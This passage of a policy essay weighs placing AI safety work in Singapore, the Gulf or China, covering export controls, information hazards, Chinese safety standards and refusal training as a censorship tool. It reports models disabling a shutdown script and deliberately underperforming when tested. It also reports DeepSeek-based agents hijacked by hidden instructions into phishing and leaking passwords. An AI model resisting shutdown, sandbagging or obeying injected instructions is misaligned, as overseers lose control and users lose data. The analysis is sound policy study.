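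### Whether Western institutes are any freer

Supporters of placement can reply that the British and American institutes also fail most of the five tests. Both are taxpayer-funded government bodies whose heads are chosen by ministers or their officials. Each government rewrote its institute's mandate in 2025, and the American centre has since stopped publishing its research. Britain also has an Official Secrets Act. Outsiders cannot be sure that either institute would publish a very damaging report about a model its government was counting on.

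Western governments have punished or obstructed scientists. In 2009 the British home secretary dismissed David Nutt, the chair of the government's drugs advisory council, for publicly arguing that alcohol did more harm than several illegal drugs. In February 2020 Helen Chu, a researcher in Seattle, could not get official permission to test flu samples for the coronavirus. Her team tested them anyway and found a local case. Regulators then ordered the team to stop because the laboratory lacked the right certification.

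Nutt and Chu fared very differently from Zhang. Several of Nutt's colleagues resigned in protest, and within months he had set up an independent committee that carried on the same research. Chu told the story to the New York Times about a week after the order to stop, and kept a university post. Neither needed to win in court, because they could turn to newspapers and new employers. Former officials were also willing to talk to reporters, which is the only reason the public knows that staff at the American centre were asked to report informally to the White House.

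Courts and legislatures also check secrecy when there is a good reason for it. Every government should, for example, withhold a working method for attacking a power grid. Legislative committees in Britain and the United States can take evidence in private and ask whether the danger justifies the secrecy. This check may fail when one party controls the whole government, but control of the American committees passes to the president's opponents in January.

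Singapore resembles the Western states more in its courts and freedom to leave the country than in its press freedom. By V-Dem's figures, its checks on the executive are about as strong as America's, but a local newspaper would be much less likely than a British one to print a leaked report against the government's wishes. All of these protections are seriously lacking in the UAE and China, and China now also restricts who may board a plane.

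The fair comparison is therefore between two imperfect bodies. In the earlier example, a host with a 0.4 chance of closing had to be at least 0.58 times as usable as the second democracy. If political pressure has reduced that democracy's usability to 0.8, the host needs a usability of only about 0.47. Singapore could reach that level for most kinds of work. An institute in Abu Dhabi or Shanghai could reach it for research on test methods or on American models, but probably not for judging whether the host's own best model is safe to release.

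## Security risks of moving safety work abroad

A safety team can do harm even if its host doesn't interfere, because some of what it knows would be useful to an attacker. Researchers use the term "information hazard" for true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. Keeping a copy at a second site protects this knowledge from loss but also makes a leak more likely. If a British institute has a 2 per cent chance of leaking its secret tests over four years, adding a copy abroad with an independent 10 per cent chance raises the chance of at least one leak to about 12 per cent.

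### How safety work can help a rival or a criminal

To find out whether a model can help with a cyber-attack, testers write realistic tasks and a way of scoring the answers. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of someone using the same tasks to train a model to be good at cyber-attacks, and the scores to check whether the training is working. Testers also learn how to get the best performance out of a model, since a test that underrates it is useless. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks. Some developers now build that instruction into their products.

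Safety research can also make models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that get higher ratings. A government can use this technique to teach a model its ideology as easily as a company can use it to teach politeness. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. RAND notes that the resulting models were no safer, but were easier to build for developers short of advanced chips, such as Chinese developers.

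Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model without paying to train it and can strip out its safeguards. Testers can usually work without a copy by querying the model on the developer's computers. But they sometimes need a version with the safeguards switched off, so their login details are also worth stealing.

Staff may also give away what they know. Criminals can bribe a tester in London as well as in Abu Dhabi, but the British government would try to stop them. In a host state, the security service itself may seek the information, using legal powers to compel an answer or influence over the tester's visa and family.

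RAND also warns that safety methods can encourage people to take more risks, as seat belts and brakes might encourage a driver to go faster. If a shared method cuts the chance of an accident by a quarter each time an army uses an AI system, total risk still rises once the army increases its use by more than a third.

### Research that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues are 22 researchers from universities, think tanks and safety groups, including Yoshua Bengio. Their study asks whether cooperation in a given area could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose other secrets, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm. They rated four areas:

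| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

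Protocols ranked safest because writing one mostly means agreeing on things everybody already knows. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes distort international standards to serve their own interests.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The two sides can agree in advance on what an inspector may learn. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, allowed observation flights only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still see how its owner protects it, and a partner that helped design the verification method could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification methods in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

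Evaluations received a worse rating because tests for biological or cyber risks draw on specialist knowledge that governments guard. Tests for false or biased answers don't have this problem. Infrastructure received the worst rating because a partner can use shared computers for almost anything. But the category also includes two testing tools, the British institute's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, which reveal very little. A sponsor should therefore check what a project would share before relying on its category's rating.

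These ratings are judgements, and nobody has measured the risks themselves. The study also doesn't estimate the benefits of cooperation. Two of its authors work at the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists. They have probably thought hard about the subject, but they are unlikely to be hostile to cooperation.

The study also deals with joint projects rather than permanent sites. A site exposes everything on its computers and all its staff, not just what partners bring to a project, so the ratings are probably too low for a Western institute in Shanghai. They may be too high for one in Singapore, which is not a rival of Britain or the United States, although Chinese and American companies work there and would be close to the institute's staff.

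RAND is more cautious and thinks the United States should probably avoid technical cooperation with China altogether. It prefers topics such as risk-management frameworks, the thresholds at which a model becomes alarming, and how to run a safety institute. It also thinks Americans could learn from China's incident reporting. When RAND's commentary was published, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of it, while American officials were still discussing it. Bucknall and colleagues therefore agree with RAND on protocols and incident reports but disagree on verification, which is technical work. Their argument on verification is better because they look at what each kind of research would reveal, while RAND's commentary does not discuss verification separately.

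### What tests of Chinese models have found

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a June report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the strongest case against helping China. Remler argues that those who want to cooperate with Beijing on shared risks are "willfully ignorant" of how the Communist Party uses AI safety as an instrument of state power. Much of the report's evidence comes from the American safety centre, which has tested several Chinese models.

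The centre found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded malware and handed over passwords. Attacks that hid instructions in the material a model was reading succeeded about 77 per cent of the time against DeepSeek's R1, compared with 27 per cent against OpenAI's o1-preview. R1 also refused harmful requests about cyber-attacks less than half as often as two American models.

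Some Chinese developers' new models refused far fewer harmful biology questions than their earlier models. Tencent's refusal rate fell from 98 to 6 per cent, ByteDance's from 96 to 7 per cent, and MiniMax's from 34 to less than 1 per cent. Remler found no technical paper in which a Chinese developer mentioned testing its model for biological risks. DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6 per cent on a text-only test of practical virology, on which human virologists averaged 22.6 per cent.

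The centre also measured how far models repeated the party's talking points, using 190 questions on Chinese history and politics. DeepSeek's score in Chinese rose from 9.3 to 25.7 per cent between two versions of R1 released four months apart. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent.

These results are easier to trust than most claims about a rival, because DeepSeek published R1's weights and anyone can repeat the tests. But they are dated, since the first R1 came out in January 2025 and Remler's benchmark data end in April 2026, before Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had also tested for biological risks in 2025, even though the developers didn't mention them in their own papers.

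Weak safeguards are a good reason to keep dangerous tests and unreleased models away from Chinese developers, but not to withhold methods for making agents harder to hijack, because the lack of such methods is the problem Remler describes.

Western institutes could do more of this testing at home. Remler writes that the British institute has never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications, and wants the American centre to publish an assessment of each major Chinese release within 72 hours. Remler suggests spending $10 million to $20 million a year on this work, at least as much as the centre's whole budget.

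### Sorting safety work by where it can go

The two studies and the American test results suggest a rough ranking, from safest to most dangerous, of the work a sponsor might move. The choice of hosts is a judgement that a strong security agreement or a bad leak could change.

| Safety work | Main reason for its place in the order | Suitable hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Published theory | Rivals can already read it | Any, including China |
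| Formats for incident reports | They set out what to report without describing a particular flaw | Any, including China |
| Verification methods | The two sides can limit what an inspection reveals | Any, if the work is open and leaves out secret hardware details |
| Interpretability | It sometimes leads to more efficient models | Singapore; in the Gulf and China, work meant for publication |
| Biological and cyber evaluations | The tests can double as training material and contain guarded knowledge | Close allies; other hosts get harmless versions |
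| Access to unreleased models | A theft or a coerced login could release abilities that nobody has learned to defend against | Allied government testers, on the developer's computers |

Some of these categories should be split because they mix low-risk and sensitive work. A format for incident reports is harmless, but a completed report may describe a flaw that the developer hasn't fixed. The pilot that Singapore's prime minister proposed in October would need rules on when to share such details. Cyber evaluations range from a security quiz to a full simulated attack on a company's network, and a team in Singapore could run the quiz with little risk.

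A host can also do sensitive work without holding the sensitive material. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials of secure computing environments in which a tester can evaluate a model without revealing the test data. If this works at scale, an institute in London could run secret tests on a model in Singapore without either side handing over its files. However, this arrangement would be less useful as a backup, because the tests would be lost if the London institute closed.

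Published theory is the safest work to move abroad, but it has the least need to move, because thousands of people have copies and it will survive the closure of any institute. A closure would be much more likely to destroy unpublished biological tests and scatter the staff who understand them, but a sponsor should be most reluctant to send those tests and staff to a non-democratic state. If they need a second site, Ottawa or Canberra is a better choice than Singapore. Singapore makes most sense for work between these extremes, such as verification, interpretability research on open models and the training of new testers. This work needs a continuing team, but a leak would do limited damage.

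### Export controls and research-security rules

American export law covers technology as well as goods. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national generally counts as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), even if both people are in the same office. A team in Singapore might therefore need a licence to show a Chinese engineer something that Singaporean colleagues could see freely. The rules mostly exempt published information and basic research that scientists intend to publish, so the safest work in the table is also the easiest to move legally.

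In January 2025 the Biden administration created a control on the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted models with published weights and closed models less powerful than the best of the published ones, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes how the Trump administration told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule in May 2025. But the administration didn't formally repeal it, and a year later the law firm Pillsbury was still warning companies that it remained legally in effect. The government removed the control on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

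An American developer may now find it easier to give a foreign institute access to a model, but the US government can still block that access by letter. It blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, three days after their release, according to the dates in Chow (2026), *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US bans Anthropic from exporting most advanced AI systems to other countries*.

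The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, so a British tester in California would have lost access along with one in Singapore. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig warned that such controls can also reach foreign staff, contractors and affiliates who use a model indirectly, for example through an internal tool that passes on their requests. An American non-profit could not have got around the order by having its Singapore office send questions through headquarters.

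The government first eased the order for some "trusted" American companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). If a later order follows the same pattern, testers abroad will be among the last to regain access.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts companies with headquarters in the United States from the November licence requirement for chips going to Singapore, if the seller files certain reports. FAR.AI's Singapore office could therefore probably get chips without a licence, while Singapore's own institute would need one. The exemption favours branches of American organisations, which are also the most exposed to trouble in the United States.

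The rule sets a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips for Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centres. A safety team that needed a few dozen would not reach the threshold alone, but a data centre with other Chinese customers might already be above it.

American research-security rules apply to people who take federal money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars researchers on federal grants from certain recruitment schemes run by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A 2021 presidential memorandum calls for security programmes, including training and checks on foreign travel, at institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funds. An American professor could still write a paper with someone at Tsinghua University, but might lose a grant by taking a paid second post there.

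British export law depends heavily on how the recipient will use the technology. Exporters need a licence for anything they know is meant for weapons of mass destruction, even if it isn't on a control list. Since 2022 the government has also been able to require one for otherwise uncontrolled technology that might serve China's military or police. Britain and the United States control exports of some hacking software and some technology for producing dangerous pathogens, so sharing the most sensitive evaluations may require a licence even when the host is friendly.

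The British government can also block a transfer under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, as it did in July 2022 when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. Chinese, Emirati and Saudi citizens need security clearance before doing advanced research in sensitive subjects at British universities. Singaporeans are exempt, which makes staff exchanges with Singapore much easier.

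These laws add months of legal work, though none forbids placement outright. A small institute may have to hire a lawyer before a second researcher.

### The cost of withholding safety methods

Much of the research that security officials might want to protect is already public, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's use of Inspect shows. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Refusing to open an office in China would not recover knowledge that has already been shared.

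Unsafe Chinese models also endanger people outside China. Remler reports that two popular American coding tools, Cursor and Windsurf, have used models from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and that the oil company Saudi Aramco has built DeepSeek into its operations. If such a model obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, the attacker may well steal American or Saudi data. A method that made Chinese agents harder to hijack would protect these users too.

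Nuclear weapons are the best-known precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. American officials later decided against sharing the technology with Pakistan, partly because they feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness. RAND adds that the Americans had working contacts with Soviet experts but not with Pakistan or China, which is a reason to keep talking to Chinese AI testers even when there is little to share.

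RAND also acknowledges some truth in the objection that China's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress speeds up. This argument is convincing for a technique that makes models more capable, but much less so for one that mainly makes them refuse to help with a biological weapon. Delaying China's access to a refusal technique by a few months gives the United States little advantage and leaves a dangerous model in circulation for longer.

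Remler found that the Chinese developers' refusal rates for biology requests recovered from their collapse only after public benchmarks had exposed it. Remler takes this as a sign that the companies were patching their models to improve their scores. That may be right, and a patched model may still fail on questions outside the benchmark. Even so, the published tests appear to have led several companies to restore a safeguard, without requiring an office in China, a grant or an export licence.

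## What host governments mean by safety

Chinese developers train their models to refuse questions about biological weapons and to avoid subjects that the Communist Party considers sensitive. In China, both count as AI safety. Alignment means getting a model to do what somebody intends, but the term doesn't specify whose intentions. A government could fear a rogue model as much as safety researchers do and still want the model to serve the ruling party. A sponsor who places work in another state therefore needs to know which risks that state's government wants to reduce, whose instructions an aligned model would follow there, and who would gain if alignment succeeded.

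### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. English speakers mostly use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks, but a Chinese reader has to work out the difference from context. The word appears in the title of the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI. Its drafters translated that part of the title as "basic security requirements", but translators at Georgetown University chose "safety" because the text is mostly about preventing accidents. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, a change that would barely show in Chinese because both names would normally use *anquan*.

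In official Chinese usage, "safety" also covers "political security", which includes the Communist Party's hold on power. A Chinese standard in force since November 2025 lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of "socialist core values", starts with incitement to subvert state power and also includes harming the national image, undermining national unity, terrorism, violence and pornography. The other four groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in fields like medicine. Most Western developers would accept nearly all of these four groups as risks. The standard does not list biological weapons or loss of human control.

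Companies must register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launching it to the public, and the standard supports that process. At least 90 per cent of a model's sampled output must be free of all 31 risks. Georgetown's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

The China Media Project, a research group, examined sample test questions that one of the bodies behind the standard had helped to write. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. The group then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's named no programmes and praised the government's work instead, while Alibaba's suggested some. The group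 put only a handful of questions to three models in 2025, but the results fit those of the American centre's much larger test of party talking points.

Severe risks are more prominent in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national standards committee. The committee describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. It calls for international norms on catastrophic risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times. It also treats the output of "illegal information" as a safety failure and lists foreign export controls as a threat to the supply of chips and software, so American chip restrictions count as an *anquan* risk.

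The 2023 rules on generative AI, the main binding regulation, are much narrower. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) describes them as requiring companies to uphold socialist core values and prevent content that incites subversion or damages the national image.

| Document | Status | Political content | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | A central requirement | Not covered |
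| National standard, 2025 | Recommended, but supports registration | At the top of the list of 31 risks | Not on the list |
| Framework 3.0, 2026 | Voluntary guidance | "Illegal information" is a safety failure | Deception, resistance to shutdown, autonomous cyber-attacks |
| Safety benchmark 2.0 from the state institute CAICT, 2026 | Voluntary tests | One category of tests | Deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse |

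In China, catastrophic risk appears only in guidance that is not formally binding. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that control of political content had driven the country's binding AI rules, and they did not expect that to change. But they noted that Chinese guidance tends to become binding much faster than its American equivalent. TC260 drafted a plan for detailed standards within four months of its first framework, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content are already in force. A law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) expects regulators to use the new framework as a benchmark.

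Official priorities have also been changing. Concordia AI reported that in November 2025 CAICT ranked loss of control as a "medium-low priority", below data leaks from chatbots, because it considered the danger very severe but unlikely in the near term. Less than three months later, CAICT added loss of control to its benchmark. Graylin and colleagues thought in July that regulators would be more open to joint work against criminals who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks than to proposals focused on loss of control. However, the internet regulator warned about loss of control in September.

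Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control. The party's fear of losing control of AI is therefore probably sincere, and it comes from the same concern for control as its censorship.

### How refusal training can serve a censor

A developer who wants a model to refuse some requests reliably goes through roughly these steps:

1. Somebody writes a list of forbidden subjects.
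2. Staff collect example questions, some forbidden and some harmless, and mark the right response to each.
3. The developer trains the model on these examples until it refuses the forbidden questions and answers the rest.
4. Testers put new questions to the model and count both kinds of mistake, wrong answers to forbidden questions and needless refusals of harmless ones.
5. The developer adds the failures to the training examples and repeats the process.

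Writing the list of prohibited questions is the only political step. If an official replaces "how to grow anthrax" with "what happened in Beijing in June 1989", the other four steps stay the same.

Research on how models work internally supports this. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found in each a single pattern of internal activity that largely controlled refusal. When they erased the pattern, the models answered harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Later work found the mechanism to be more complicated, but a method that can make a model refuse harmless requests can also make it refuse political ones.

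China's national standard follows the same steps. Developers need at least 500 test questions that a model must refuse, covering both subversion and violence, and at least 500 that it must not refuse, including some about China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs. A model that avoids politics altogether would therefore fail. It has to discuss the approved political topics within the limits set by the content rules.

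Better methods also make censorship easier to keep in place. Suppose that one question in 100 is about a banned subject, and that a model refuses 95 per cent of those questions and 10 per cent of all others. Out of 10,000 questions, it refuses 95 that the censor wants refused and needlessly refuses 990 others. Customers will complain, which gives the developer a reason to loosen the controls. If a new method cuts the needless refusals from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the model needlessly refuses only 99 questions, and most people will rarely notice that it censors anything.

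Other safety methods have the same double use. Defences against "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards, block both a criminal seeking malware and a student asking about banned history. Developers can remove weapons research from training data, as the 2025 version of TC260's framework recommended, but they can also remove political writing. Under the national standard, they should reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

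These controls can also remain in a model when it is used abroad. Wang cites a chatbot in Uganda, built on an Alibaba model, that repeated official Chinese views on China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Some foreign companies that adopted a DeepSeek model tried to remove its bias and failed, while others did not try.

Chinese developers already have methods that work well enough for making models refuse political questions, so withholding Western methods would do little to limit censorship. A sponsor could do more good by supplying what the Chinese list lacks, such as questions for testing models on biology, which are useless to a censor. These questions should reveal no expert knowledge, to avoid creating a security risk.

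Western models also have lists of forbidden subjects, which companies write with little public say. In July 2025 President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, which gave officials some influence over what counts as bias. A Chinese company that rejects the official list cannot legally launch its chatbot, whereas the American order covers only government purchases and companies can challenge it in court. Americans can also switch to a model with different rules.

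### How far the concerns overlap

The best evidence that Chinese and Western researchers worry about the same things is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 evaluation of about 20 Chinese and foreign models. Its seven areas were cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. A safety team at a Western developer could have drawn up the same list. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that summer that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

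The China Media Project disputes this. It notes that 10 of the 17 companies that signed China's safety commitments in December 2024 also contributed to the national standard, which includes political test questions. The project infers that the companies understood "safety" in the commitments as putting political security first. That inference goes too far, because the standard applies to public chatbots, and a company can obey it and still worry about a model that deceives its makers. But Clark's sentence is also too broad, since it describes researchers better than the state. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai laboratory, described the official position more exactly. According to China Daily (2025), he wrote that the framework was meant to guard national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

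Some Chinese proposals go further than most Western law. Concordia AI reports that Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have the power to suspend the development of AI that could threaten human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. But Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a general AI law.

Experts from rival countries can agree more easily if they leave politics out. The first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, covered only technical research and excluded AI policy. Yang, in *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore’s Position in International Ethical Fragmentation*, objects that political and cultural judgements decide what counts as "safety" and "risk" in the first place. This objection applies to a phrase like "harmful content", but much less to whether a model copies itself to another computer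 without permission, which researchers in Beijing and Boston can measure in the same way. Limiting the document to technical research therefore worked best for the risks that a hedge against severe AI accidents would need to cover.

Singapore's aims are mostly commercial and diplomatic. Its national AI strategy describes international work on AI as important for its position as a "trusted hub". Singapore restricts speech, but it has not made a party's ideology the main test of a safe model. The UAE aims to become a world leader in AI by 2031, and Saudi Arabia treats AI as part of its plan to depend less on oil. Official documents in both Gulf states mostly use "safety" to mean ethical principles, cybersecurity and reliable services. Neither state has published anything as detailed as China's list of political risks, but a company that offers a chatbot there must still account for the host's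 speech laws.

### Whether democracies should hold the most powerful AI

If an aligned model serves whoever controls it, it matters who that is. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the main infrastructure for advanced AI "must be controlled by America, not some dictator in the Middle East". Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a related case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

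1. Very advanced AI will give its holder a large, perhaps decisive, military and economic advantage.
2. The advantage may last, because AI can help to build better AI. Amodei wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".
3. Democracies are less likely than dictatorships to use such power to oppress people, because courts, elections and a free press limit their leaders.
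4. Export controls on chips can keep democracies ahead, and a comfortable lead gives them time to make their systems safe.

So democracies should get there first and keep the most powerful systems at home.

The claim about military advantage is open to doubt, because most wars are limited and the side with better technology often loses the will to continue, as the United States did in Afghanistan. Supporters can answer that AI may give a bigger advantage than any earlier technology, and that even a modest chance of this is worth preparing for. A lasting lead is also doubtful while Chinese open models are only months behind. Trying to gain one may make the rival hurry, and a race leaves both sides less time for safety work.

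Export controls also make diplomacy harder, because someone who wants China to stay behind is badly placed to persuade it to slow down, even if there are good reasons for both. In September 2026 Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown in frontier development that would "require cooperation with China", according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). An analyst quoted there said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering".

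The comparison between governments is the strongest part of the argument. The United States is far more democratic than China by V-Dem's scores, and it would be strange to ignore the difference. But the American score fell sharply in a single year, and a ten-year lead would span at least two presidential elections, so nobody can know today who would control the system at the end.

Powerful AI could also weaken the checks that make democracies safer. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone seizing power has always needed many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did their work, a small group could seize power without them, in Washington as well as in Beijing. On this view, the danger is the concentration of power itself, and the remedy is to prevent any one person or company from controlling the most capable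 systems alone. Amodei seems to accept part of this argument. In a January 2026 essay, he listed the actors he feared most in this respect and put democracies with advanced AI directly after the Chinese Communist Party.

Another reply is that work on preventing loss of control should be open to all, because a model nobody controls threatens everyone, whoever built it. But some methods for keeping a model under control also make it more useful to its owner. Suppose that sharing such a method with a dictatorship cuts the chance of a worldwide loss of control by one percentage point. If losing control would be five times as bad as a lasting global dictatorship, sharing is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of that dictatorship by more than five points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the limit is one point. Much of the disagreement about sharing is over these numbers, which nobody can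 measure.

The argument for democratic control supports keeping frontier model weights and the largest data centres out of the Gulf and China. It applies much less to a team of 20 testers in Singapore, because they would not control any powerful system.

### A perfectly obedient model

Suppose that researchers at an institute placed in a host state find a way to make any model do exactly what its operator intends. The model never deceives its operator or resists shutdown, and it helps with anything the operator asks. Accidents caused by models pursuing their own goals would stop in every state that adopted the method, and the whole world would be safer from such accidents. The method's other effects would depend on who operated the models.

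In the United States, most operators would be private companies and their customers. The government would be one of the largest customers, and a president could replace officials who might object to an illegal order with AI agents that always obey. Former officials revealed the pressure on the American safety centre, but an obedient model would not have disclosed it. Congress and the courts could still intervene, but they would have fewer witnesses.

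Singapore would gain a lot because its appeal as a trading city depends on reliability, which it could finally guarantee. Its operators would mostly be banks, government agencies and foreign companies. The government could also monitor speech more cheaply, though courts with some independence would remain. If the models were American, their developers in California might keep the highest level of control, and the models would then follow Singaporean operators' instructions only within limits those developers set.

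In the UAE and Saudi Arabia the method would strengthen the ruling families directly. A ruler whose guards, analysts and censors were obedient machines would have fewer insiders to fear. About nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreigners, so the state depends on people with limited loyalty to it, and the method would remove much of that dependence. As in Singapore, American developers could keep some control, unless the government seized the data centres or used open models.

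China would feel the largest effects, good and bad, because it has its own frontier developers and no foreign company could limit what the operators did. If honest models reported directly to Beijing, local officials would find it harder to hide an outbreak, as officials in Wuhan did in 2020. The same reports could identify people planning a protest. With obedient police machines, the government would also have had less reason to give in to the 2022 protests against its zero-Covid policy.

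A model that obeys its operator only within the law would help a great deal in the United States and a fair amount in Singapore. In China and the UAE, where the law punishes criticism of the state, such a model would enforce censorship more faithfully than many human officials do. A model with a few fixed limits of its own, such as never helping anyone to seize power or track down critics, would be safer in all these states. But a government that had the model's weights could train those limits out, and the method used to make models obedient would make that easier.

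A sponsor can reduce the problem by choosing what kind of alignment work to place. A test that reveals whether a model is deceiving its operator or resisting shutdown helps everyone detect the same danger, and it adds less to a ruler's power than a method for making the model obey. It still adds some, because a developer can train a model to pass the test. But the difference is large enough that the sponsor should prefer such tests for a site in Abu Dhabi or Shanghai. Research on obedience would be better kept in states where people can still refuse an order and say so publicly.

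## Whether placement can be justified and its findings trusted

Even if a sponsor chose harmless work and a careful host, critics could object that nobody should set up an institute under an unelected government, and that nobody elsewhere should believe its results. Both objections concern legitimacy. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of the word for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. An institution is legitimate in the moral sense if it has the right to exercise authority, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has that right. Similarly, an institute in Abu Dhabi might deserve trust in Brussels but never receive it.

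### Where a safety body gets its authority

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) splits the case for obeying a democratic government into two parts. Input legitimacy means that people have a say in the decisions that bind them, and output legitimacy means that those decisions serve their common interest.

A safety body in the UAE would have almost no input legitimacy, because residents cannot vote out the government above it. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, relay Scharpf's point that all advanced democracies delegate some work, such as central banking and criminal prosecution, instead of putting it to voters. British voters don't choose the staff of the British institute, but they can remove the government that supervises it. Independent trustees and foreign auditors might improve an institute in Abu Dhabi, but they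 would not give Emiratis that power.

Supporters of placement can put more weight on results. If a team in Abu Dhabi finds that a model can attack power grids, people everywhere are safer, however the host government came to power. In a later essay in German, Scharpf gave output legitimacy priority because people need government to solve problems they cannot solve alone or by voluntary cooperation. But his standard for output requires more than good results, because it also covers what a government must not do, and so includes individual rights, independent courts and public criticism of officials. Singapore offers some of these protections, while the UAE and China offer very few.

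How much the missing mandate matters depends on what the institute does. Scharpf was writing about binding decisions that a state can enforce. Testers who publish a result bind nobody, so they need honesty and skill more than a mandate, while a body that could block a model's release would need all three. Since legal authority cannot move abroad, placement mostly concerns testers, and the missing mandate is a weaker objection to them than it would be to an international regulator in Abu Dhabi.

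Buchanan and Keohane offer a more practical standard for international bodies that no electorate controls. Such a body should not persist in serious injustice, should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and should live up to its stated aims. Outsiders often can't check these things, so Buchanan and Keohane presume that a body is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information they would need. By that standard the American centre, which has stopped publishing its research, currently does worse than Singapore's institute. The comparison with alternatives counts more against the Gulf, because an institute in Abu Dhabi would have a weak claim to support if a team in Ottawa could do the same work better at a similar cost.

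### Contributing to a host's wrongs

Critics also object that a sponsor becomes complicit in what the host government does to its people. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity narrowly, as a secondary contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. The contribution must be at least potentially causal.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, sets out their way of assessing blame as a formula:

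blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

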